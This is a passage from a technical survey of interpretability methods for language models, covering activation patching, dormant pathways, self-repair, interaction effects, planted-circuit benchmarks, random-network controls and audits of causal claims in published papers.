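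Patching is safer when the prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The correlation was 0.509 when they replaced the names in the gift task with three unrelated ones.

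Researchers should report whether the output is still coherent, for example by measuring how often the model gives one of the permitted answers. Incoherent output raises the survival rate if a test counts any change as a success. It lowers the rate if the test requires a particular change, as happened when steering made Gemma's stories incoherent.

The control should disturb the network as much as the real intervention does. If the candidate neurons have means near 10 and the random ones near 0, zero ablation barely changes the random ones, so too many candidates pass. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, recommend recording the activations that each intervention produces and matching their ranges before comparing experiments. They compared patching one component at a time with patching two together. In 105 of 185 runs, patching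 one at a time seemed better at testing some hypotheses, but those patches covered a wider range of values. When both methods used the same range, the number fell to 9.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) includes a control for general disruption. The researchers steered, patched and added noise to Gemma 3's activations at the token position where they believed the model prepares its stated confidence, and did the same at the next position. The activations moved about as far from their normal values at both positions, but the effects on stated confidence were very different. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation, but still possible, since later layers may use little information from the second position, in which case changes there would disrupt them less.

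## Dormant pathways, self-repair and interactions

Liu and Chen had to build the hidden pathways in their models. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had argued earlier that ordinary language models already contain such pathways and that patching along a single direction can switch them on (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*). A useless direction then passes the test because of how other parts of the network respond. A useful component can likewise fail a test if later layers make up for its loss or if it only works together with a second component.

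### Directions that read one thing and write another

To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, researchers change only the part of the activation $h$ that lies along $v$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v^{\top} h_{\text{source}} - v^{\top} h)\, v$$

The direction inside the brackets measures how much the two prompts differ, and the same direction outside them determines what the patch writes into the network. A direction can therefore succeed by combining two components, neither of which would work alone. One is *disconnected*: it differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the network uses it. The other is *dormant*: it could change the output, but it has the same value on both prompts. Patching along their sum picks up the difference in the disconnected component and writes it into the dormant one.

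Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units with activations $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$. The third unit carries the signal, the first is disconnected and the second is dormant. Suppose a researcher patches along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

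- The hidden activations are (5, 0, 5) in the source run and (1, 0, 1) in the other.
- Along the chosen direction, they differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0).
- The patched activations are (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch produces exactly the output we would expect if the direction carried the input, but it doesn't change the unit that actually carries the input.

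MLP layers leave plenty of room for this. GPT-2 small's MLPs have 3,072 neurons and compress their activations to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions can't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a dormant pathway in the gift task, where the model needs to know which of two names came first. They used DAS to train one direction for this in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream just after it. They then removed the part of each direction that later computation can't read. (For the residual stream, they counted a part as readable if the three heads that copy the name could read it.)

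| Patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, readable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the part of each direction that can't affect the output by itself eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the residual-stream direction's. Patching the whole MLP activation even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which can't contain a learned mechanism for tracking names.

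They got similar results for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For each pair of facts, they trained a direction to change the model's answer, for example to make it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The trained directions often worked, but the effect disappeared when they kept only the readable part of the direction or patched the whole MLP activation.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

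Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these directions illusions. They argue that real activations vary along directions that later layers don't read, so a good description of what a network represents may well include some of that variation.

They also argue that the test rejects the correct answer in the three-unit network. The direction of the third unit, (0, 0, 1), carries the signal. It splits into a readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an unreadable part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). With only the readable part in the formula, the direction keeps a fifth of its effect, so patching from input 5 into input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

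This calculation leaves the readable part shorter than length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it would make the discrepancy larger, but rescaling makes the discrepancy smaller. Patching along $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$ gives activations of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the direction keeps its full effect. The misleading direction also keeps its full effect after rescaling, because a network with one output reads only one direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

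Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. GPT-2 gets the gift task right 91.6% of the time, so they regard a direction that flips 4.2% of answers as finding nothing. They point out that a model's logit difference can halve when its probability for the right name falls only from 50.5% to 50.25%. But the average logit difference in this task is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and reducing that difference by 46.7% lowers the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial shift for one component.

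Their objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may do nothing more general than produce the other prompt's answer. The directions are therefore poor evidence about how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, but the experiment still shows that a direction can change an answer without locating a fact.

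Wu and colleagues repeated the gift experiment and agreed with Makelov and colleagues that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. Their patches flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two groups still disagree about whether a direction that relies on unread activity can belong to a correct explanation. Makelov and colleagues concede that an MLP could contain two real pathways that normally cancel out, and that the patch could be disturbing only one of them. They think this is unlikely because, by their argument, such a direction should exist in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate, and the result with random weights supports this prediction. The experiments support the claim that the direction can influence the answer, but they are evidence against the MLP normally carrying name order.

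The residual-stream direction may not be fully successful either. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream, so the network doesn't produce all of that effect itself. Training a direction to have the largest possible effect may make it capture more than the variable it is supposed to represent.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

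Dormant pathways may also explain a puzzle about editing facts. Meng and co-workers chose where to edit a model using noise-based patching, which they called causal tracing. Their editing method, ROME, changes the output matrix of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work better in the layers where tracing locates a fact.

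The study used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, could recall. For each fact, it measured the effect of restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. It then edited the fact at different layers, for example to change the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. An edit's score was the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

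At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

These percentages should be read with caution. The average edit score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The last layer probably also accounts for much of the 94.7%. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with stricter measures, such as whether the edit carried over to paraphrases and left similar facts unchanged. They also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all the tasks and editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

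A successful edit is poor evidence that a layer stores a fact, since edits succeed in nearly every layer. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL with interventions along single directions. When they removed the unreadable part of each direction, every edit score fell below 0.001. An edit can thus create a new pathway through an MLP that never held the fact, which would explain why edits succeed in so many layers. This doesn't matter if the goal is to change the model, but it is a problem for anyone who uses the edit to confirm where a fact is stored.

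Tracing measures where activations carry a fact during a normal run, while editing tests whether changing the weights at a given place can override that fact. A finding can therefore hold up under tracing and still be useless for choosing where to edit. Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is wrong.

### Self-repair

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant if later components change their output to compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this *self-repair* by comparing a layer's *direct effect* with its *total effect*. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let everything after it respond. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation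 also deprives later layers of information.

McGrath and colleagues ablated each layer of Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing its activations with those from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. After an ablation, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. For ablations of the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

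If later layers compensate for 70% of an ablated layer's effect, a layer that directly adds 1 logit would appear to add only 0.3. It would then fail a study that required an effect of 0.5 logits. A random control wouldn't correct this error, because it doesn't restore the part of the effect that later layers compensated for.

"Interpretability in the Wild", which described the gift circuit, suggested that self-repair might come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But self-repair also occurs in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

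Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many late heads showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

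Some self-repair happens without any component doing a new job. Before the output, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor $S'$ and everything that remains grows. If nothing else responds, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

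where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head adds 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as a rough guide because they had to cap extreme values.

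Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally oppose the head. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ in response, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda call this *anti-erasure*. A few neurons accounted for much of this effect. In over 40% of the cases examined in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 could make up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect, though which neurons did so varied between prompts.

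*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair often comes from components that already opposed the ablated one before the ablation. In the gift task, all seven heads that followed the paper's predicted pattern were of this kind. "Self-repair" may therefore be a misleading name for much of the phenomenon, but ablation still understates what the opposed component contributes.

Backup heads are hard to find by ablating one head at a time, because they do little until the main heads are gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to pick out the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small from the 141 heads outside the main name-copying group. Ranking heads by the damage from ablating each one gave an AUROC of 0.60, slightly better than chance. Ranking them by how much that damage grew after the three main heads were removed gave 0.94.

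Rushing and Nanda expect researchers to find most of a circuit despite self-repair. A few components usually have much larger effects than the rest, so they still stand out after losing much of their measured effect. Borderline components are more likely to be missed. This matters more for a survival rate than for a map of a circuit, because a borderline component counts as much as a dominant one in the rate.

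### Two toy networks

Even without self-repair, a component can pass when researchers patch in one direction and fail when they patch in the other. For example, one network might compute $y = ab$ and another $y = \max(a, b)$. Both output 1 on the clean inputs ($a = b = 1$) and 0 on the corrupted inputs ($a = b = 0$).

| Intervention | $y = ab$ | $y = \max(a, b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Restore $a$ in the corrupted run (denoising) | 1 × 0 = 0, no recovery | max(1, 0) = 1, full recovery |
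| Corrupt $a$ in the clean run (noising) | 0 × 1 = 0, full loss | max(0, 1) = 1, no loss |

The results for $b$ are the same. In the first network, restoring either input alone has no effect, while corrupting either one removes the whole output. In the second, restoring either input recovers the whole output, while corrupting only one has no effect.

Suppose a researcher has 20 correlational findings, all about inputs to networks like the first. With the same networks, prompts and pass mark, noising gives a survival rate of 100% and denoising gives 0%. If half the findings instead come from each kind of network, both tests give 50%, but no finding survives both. These results are correct, because the product needs both inputs and the maximum needs only one. It would be a mistake to report either test's result as showing whether the network uses $a$.

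### Interaction effects

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a general account of this difference. Let $Y_{pm}$ be the output when the model runs on prompt $p$ and one component takes its activation from prompt $m$, where 1 stands for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one. Denoising then measures the *pure indirect effect* (PIE), and noising measures what they call the *natural indirect effect* (NIE):

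$$\text{PIE} = Y_{01} - Y_{00}, \qquad \text{NIE} = Y_{11} - Y_{10}$$

The difference between them is the *interaction* (INT):

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

INT is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the product and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the maximum. A positive interaction means the component has a larger effect when the rest of the model has clean information, and a negative interaction means it has a smaller one. The effect measured by noising includes this term, so noising doesn't isolate what the component contributes by itself.

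Every component in a transformer can interact in this way because the residual stream carries other information around it. If the later layers are smooth, the interaction equals

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\bar{H}$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output. The interaction vanishes if the change of prompt leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged. It also vanishes if the later layers simply add the two effects, as $y = a + b$ would. Otherwise it tends to be small when both changes are small. If both are half as large and the curvature stays the same, the interaction is a quarter as large.

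That is why noising and denoising ranked heads almost identically when two prompts differed in one word. The agreement can be far lower than the rank correlation of 0.509 found for GPT-2 small with unrelated names. It was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on the same task and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on a task that involves comparing years. By contrast, interactions were practically absent from 99 of 129 transformers compiled from known programs, so patching may look more dependable in such models than it is in trained ones.

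### The GPT-2 gift circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. The table gives results in logits for six of the 26 heads in the published circuit.

| Head | Denoising (PIE) | Noising (NIE) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest name-copying head | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
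| Second name-copying head | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| S-Inhibition head | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| Induction head | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| Previous-token head | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 |
| Head that lowers the right name's score | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

The name-copying heads behave somewhat like inputs to the maximum. Restoring the strongest one supplies the right name directly, but corrupting it has little effect because other heads can still supply the name. The induction head is more like an input to the product. It helps detect which name the sentence repeats, but restoring it alone has no effect because the corrupted prompt doesn't contain the right name for later heads to copy.

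If passing means ranking among the top 26 heads, the size of the published circuit, then all nine heads that detect repeated names or record the previous token pass with noising (100%), but only one passes with denoising (11%). Noising can also understate a head's importance. Four backup heads that copy names rank between 4th and 12th with denoising, but between 15th and 128th with noising.

When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, the interactions nearly disappear and the noising and denoising rankings agree, but all four induction heads fall outside the top 26 in the noising ranking. Close agreement between the two methods therefore doesn't guarantee that either has found the whole circuit.

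A negative interaction also doesn't prove that a head is a backup. For three of the four name-copying backups, ablating the main copying heads barely changed the effect of ablating the backup. Another backup had only a small interaction by itself, but its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 logits once the main heads were ablated. Researchers can find such relationships only by ablating heads together, not by scoring each head alone.

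In the largest group experiment, ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. So these heads help the model when the circuit is working and push it towards the wrong name when it isn't.

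## Networks whose mechanism is known in advance

The comparison of noising and denoising in GPT-2 small treated the published gift circuit as correct, but researchers had also used interventions to find that circuit, so it may contain mistakes. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) patched GPT-2 small's components with activations from other prompts and found that some components outside the circuit changed the answer more often than some inside it. Patching the first layer's MLP changed 99.9% of answers, yet the circuit omits this MLP because the researchers who found the circuit hadn't studied it. To count a test's errors, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. The bracket-sequence transformers only partly qualify, because the researchers knew the rules of the task but not how the networks had learned to follow them.

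### Sensitivity and specificity

A causal test can reject a component that belongs to the mechanism, or pass one that doesn't. Two rates describe these errors:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{true components that pass}}{\text{all true components}}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{\text{other components that fail}}{\text{all other components}}$$

Suppose a mechanism uses 10 of a network's 100 components, and a test passes 8 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90. The test's sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 81/90, or 90%. A higher pass mark usually raises specificity and lowers sensitivity. Self-repair lowers sensitivity, and dormant pathways lower specificity.

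The same rates can be calculated for a correlational method by counting its positive findings as passes. Researchers who know both rates for a causal test can also use them to correct an observed survival rate for the test's errors.

### A property the task doesn't need

To measure the specificity of probing, researchers need a property that doesn't help a network do its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, created one by filtering the training data. They trained networks to classify whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the classification. They made similar sets in which every subject or every object was singular, and trained comparison networks on equally large samples of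 the full data.

The table gives probe accuracy for one of the four network designs, where guessing scores 50%. The last two columns are for networks that started with random word vectors instead of vectors trained earlier on other text.

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training | Varied, random word vectors | Constant, random word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
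| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Probes could decode a property almost as well when it was useless for the task. They scored between 72% and 83% on the useless property in all 12 combinations of the four designs and three properties. Scoring above chance therefore had a specificity of zero as a test of whether the task requires a property. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, but the probes still scored 61% to 71% without them.

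Ravichander and colleagues got a similar result on artificial strings. They trained networks to check whether two strings of *a*s and *b*s start with the same letter, and inserted a *c* at a random position in half the strings. Probes could detect the *c* well above chance, though less well in networks with smaller activations, which may have less room for irrelevant information.

These networks didn't need the property, but they may still have used it. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might react differently to a present-tense one. Ravichander and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations to find out.

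### Circuits planted in transformers

*Tracr* compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which component carries out each step. Most of the weights and activations in such a transformer are zero, so it doesn't represent trained transformers well. Gupta and colleagues therefore used Tracr's programs as a guide for training more realistic transformers. They assigned each step of a program to a component. During training, they patched that component with its activation from another input, made the same change in the program, and penalised the transformer if its output differed from the program's.

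Training a network to give the right result when the chosen components are patched doesn't confine the mechanism to those components. Suppose one component should compute $3x + 2$, and two others output $x$ and $-x$. The extra outputs cancel, so patching the first component always gives the right result, but patching either of the others also changes the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also patched the components outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. They trained each transformer until both kinds of patch gave the right result every time on held-out data.

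InterpBench now contains 86 of these transformers. For the 16 that the paper mainly studies, Gupta and colleagues report how often ablating each component changes the answer. In the table, a component passes if ablating it changes more than 10% of answers.

| Replacement | Models in which a component outside the circuit passes | Models in which a circuit component fails |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled value | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
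| Mean | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Zero | 5 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

The perfect specificity of resampling is not very informative, because training stopped only once resampling gave the right results. Mean ablation, a more independent check, did equally well. With a pass mark of 50%, though, at least one circuit component would fail in 4 of the 16 models under resampling and in 8 under mean ablation.

Zero ablation did much worse. In one model, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed 75% of answers. In another, zeroing the circuit's components changed no answers, while zeroing a component outside it changed 10%.

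A constant output counts as part of the circuit only under zero ablation, as in the compiled transformer that Miller and colleagues studied. That may explain some of these apparent errors, because the training allows components outside the circuit to add constant outputs. Most of the outside components with large effects under zero ablation had outputs that varied little between inputs. Zero ablation also detected the circuit component that resampling and mean ablation both missed, changing 35% of answers.

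Besides checking components one by one, Gupta and colleagues tested methods that search for the whole circuit. *ACDC* works backwards from the output, patches each connection and discards it if the effect is below a threshold. Earlier studies mostly judged such methods against circuits that people had worked out by hand, and found little difference between ACDC and *subnetwork probing*, which learns which components to keep. Judged against the planted circuits, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen AUROC from ACDC's results is higher than one from subnetwork probing's about 74% of the time.

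Attribution patching with integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC. Ordinary attribution patching did poorly, although it had done well on the trained language models in MIB. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their transformers, possibly because they had trained the models to such a strict standard. The way they planted the circuits may therefore have affected which method looked best.

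### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so any learned mechanism a method seems to find in it is a false positive. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge which marked tokens had activated the feature. The scores for these judgments overlapped between the largest trained model and its randomised copies. In small models, the randomised copies scored somewhat lower.

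The labels for the randomised copies could still be accurate. One feature in a randomised copy of the largest model responded to the word "tasks", and its label mentioned tasks and responsibilities. A random network still turns the same token into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that token. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell to about chance. They also found, though the label scores didn't show it, that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in the randomised copies mostly responded to one or a few.

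Heap and colleagues don't calculate what share of the trained models' results the random ones reproduce. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a related baseline, in which the language model is intact but parts of the SAE are kept at or close to random values. The table compares these baselines with fully trained SAEs, mainly on Gemma-2 2B. The last column is the baseline's gain over an uninformative score of 0.5, divided by the trained SAE's gain.

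| Test | Trained SAE | Baseline | Share of the gain reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting from a label whether a text activates the feature | 0.90 | 0.87 | 93% |
| Recognising a concept from the best single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 86% |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | all of it |

The third test is causal. For example, Korznikov and colleagues copied feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as its language. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

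The baseline that matched the trained SAEs on this test started with random directions, which could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to their starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. This limit allows considerable movement, because a direction can meet it and still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to its starting point. In an activation of 2,304 numbers, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to a random one. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained SAEs. The frozen directions thus achieved roughly a third to a half of the trained SAEs' gain. The causal test can therefore distinguish learned directions from random ones only partly, perhaps because the researchers also trained the choice of which feature values to copy, and the SAE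 offered 73,728 features to choose from.

Korznikov and colleagues measured the sensitivity of SAEs directly, using artificial activations that each combined about 20 of 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic version, where some directions were far more common than others, three of the four kinds of SAE found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43%. Yet all four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations.

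Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose making random networks a routine control. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "significant" activity, because the standard analysis hadn't corrected for the number of places it searched. They apply the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised copies, then calculate

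$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network}}{B + 1}$$

With the 20 copies used, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a finding can pass at the 5% level only if the trained network scores better than every copy.

In BERT, probes for whether a film review is positive beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish BERT from its random copies at any layer. The probes' success is therefore not evidence that BERT has learned about sentiment. It may still have done so, since a test with 20 copies can miss real differences, and the gap between BERT and its copies grew in the later layers. Probes for part of speech passed the test only in BERT's middle layers. In Pythia-160M, probes for the coordinates of places passed in the final layers.

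Causal tests can also find mechanisms in random networks if researchers search freely enough. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction in an MLP with random weights. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed nonlinear maps between activations and the variables of a proposed algorithm. More than 80% of the time, patches made with these maps in randomly initialised models gave the answer that the algorithm predicted. They conclude that such a test is vacuous unless researchers limit the kinds of map in advance.

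### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation can get a perfect score on the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs, A and B, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The network was small enough for them to list and test all its possible circuits.

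They first removed parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to describe each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as "A or B", that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 536 descriptions per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. In a separate search, they started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under patching. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

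One circuit from another XOR network shows how this happens. In half of its 24 descriptions, the first neuron represents "not both" and the second represents "neither". In the other half, the roles are swapped. Each neuron's activation has three levels, depending on whether zero, one or two inputs are 1. A cut between the levels for zero and one gives "neither", and a cut between the levels for one and two gives "not both". XOR needs both cuts, and either neuron can supply either one.

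Patching can rule out some of these descriptions. If a neuron only encodes whether neither input is 1, copying its activation from an input with two 1s to an input with one 1 shouldn't change the output. In the same network, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR, and only four matched perfectly under patching. Four is a slight overcount, because two of them are the same computation with 0 and 1 swapped ("A or B, but not both" and "not both, and not neither"). But the matches also differ in where the computation happens, since "A or B" could be in either of two neurons.

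Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one match. The median number of matches rose from 8 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 3,700 in networks with five.

A causal test checks an explanation's predictions for a particular set of interventions, so two explanations that make the same predictions for those interventions will both pass or both fail. A pass rules out explanations with different predictions, such as the other 52 formulas, but doesn't distinguish between those that remain. This limit matters when a researcher claims to have found *the* mechanism, though Méloux and colleagues note that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

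### From planted to learned mechanisms

Error rates from these networks may not carry over to language models. Each InterpBench transformer has at most four heads per layer and carries out a single algorithm, while a language model uses the same components for many tasks. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that circuits are already harder to find in their transformers than in Tracr's, so sensitivity may fall further in more realistic networks.

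It isn't clear whether non-unique explanations are more or less of a problem in language models than in these small networks. Méloux and colleagues found more explanations as networks grew, but fewer as they trained a network on more tasks at once, up to four. Language models are much larger and do many more tasks. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

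Planting a circuit also removes some of the main causes of error. Gupta and colleagues trained their transformers so that patching a circuit component changed the output exactly as the program specified, which prevents backup components from compensating. They also trained the components outside the circuit not to affect the output when patched. Language models aren't trained this way, so a test that scores perfectly on InterpBench could still miss a language model head that has backups, or accept a direction that affects the output through a dormant pathway.

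## What audits of published papers show

Each survival rate in the earlier sections comes from candidates that one study chose to test, so these rates don't give a rate for published findings in general. In 2026, several groups surveyed many interpretability papers. They recorded how strongly the papers word their claims, whether they state their assumptions and whether their code runs, but not how often the findings survive a causal test.

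### Wording and evidence

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026 and compared each claim's wording with the method behind it. They used Judea Pearl's *causal ladder*, which sorts questions into three rungs:

- Association: does A vary with B?
- Intervention: does changing A change B?
- Counterfactual: for this particular input, would B have been different if A had been?

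Methods and the wording of claims can both be placed on a causal ladder, which rises from association to intervention to counterfactual. Probing and attention maps are associational methods, while patching, ablation and steering are interventional. In a claim, "is decodable from" is associational, "mediates" is interventional, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" count as counterfactual. A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher rung than its method.

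Of the 186 claims, 36 rested on observational methods and 150 on interventional ones. Joshi and colleagues could score 185 of them and found a gap in 99 (53.5%, 95% interval 44% to 63%). The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two rungs for 23. A two-rung gap can occur only when a paper describes an observational result in counterfactual terms, so all 23 were among the 36 observational claims, or about 64% of them. A reader could easily take these correlational findings for an account of how the network works.

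The rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps. The rate averaged 64% in papers that describe circuits and 35% in applied papers, which mostly report how well a system performs.

The count depends heavily on how one reads a few words. Many researchers say "encodes" when they mean "is decodable from", and Joshi and colleagues' own checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as an association. They also score "may encode" as "encodes", and count a gap when a paper calls a component "necessary" after ablating it, although ablation is the usual test of necessity. When they excused 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional phrases, the rate fell to 47%.

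Language models did most of the annotation. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main set with human oversight, and 84% of the 43 claims checked against the original papers needed no correction. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then classified every claim from a fixed prompt. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.66 for the method's rung and 0.56 for the wording's rung. Agreement on the wording's rung was therefore below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance.

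DeepSeek V3 found a gap in 34% of claims, Claude Opus 4.5 in 42%, and Mistral Large in 66%. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was nearly 12 points lower than in its earlier result. The interval of 44% to 63% covers uncertainty from the choice of papers but not from the choice of annotator, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Joshi and colleagues stress that the gap rate measures wording, not whether findings are reliable. One of their examples of overstated language comes from a paper whose findings several groups have replicated. The annotators also looked for evidence that each claim had been replicated, but Joshi and colleagues report no replication rate. The 53.5% gap rate therefore can't be read as a failure rate, because a paper can overstate a true finding or describe a false one cautiously.

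### Unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state the assumptions their causal conclusions depend on. For activation patching, they list three: the chosen components account for every causal pathway, the patch doesn't activate dormant pathways, and the output measure captures the behaviour being studied. Self-repair, the hidden pathways in GPT-2's MLPs, and the disagreements between probability and logit difference can each violate one of these assumptions.

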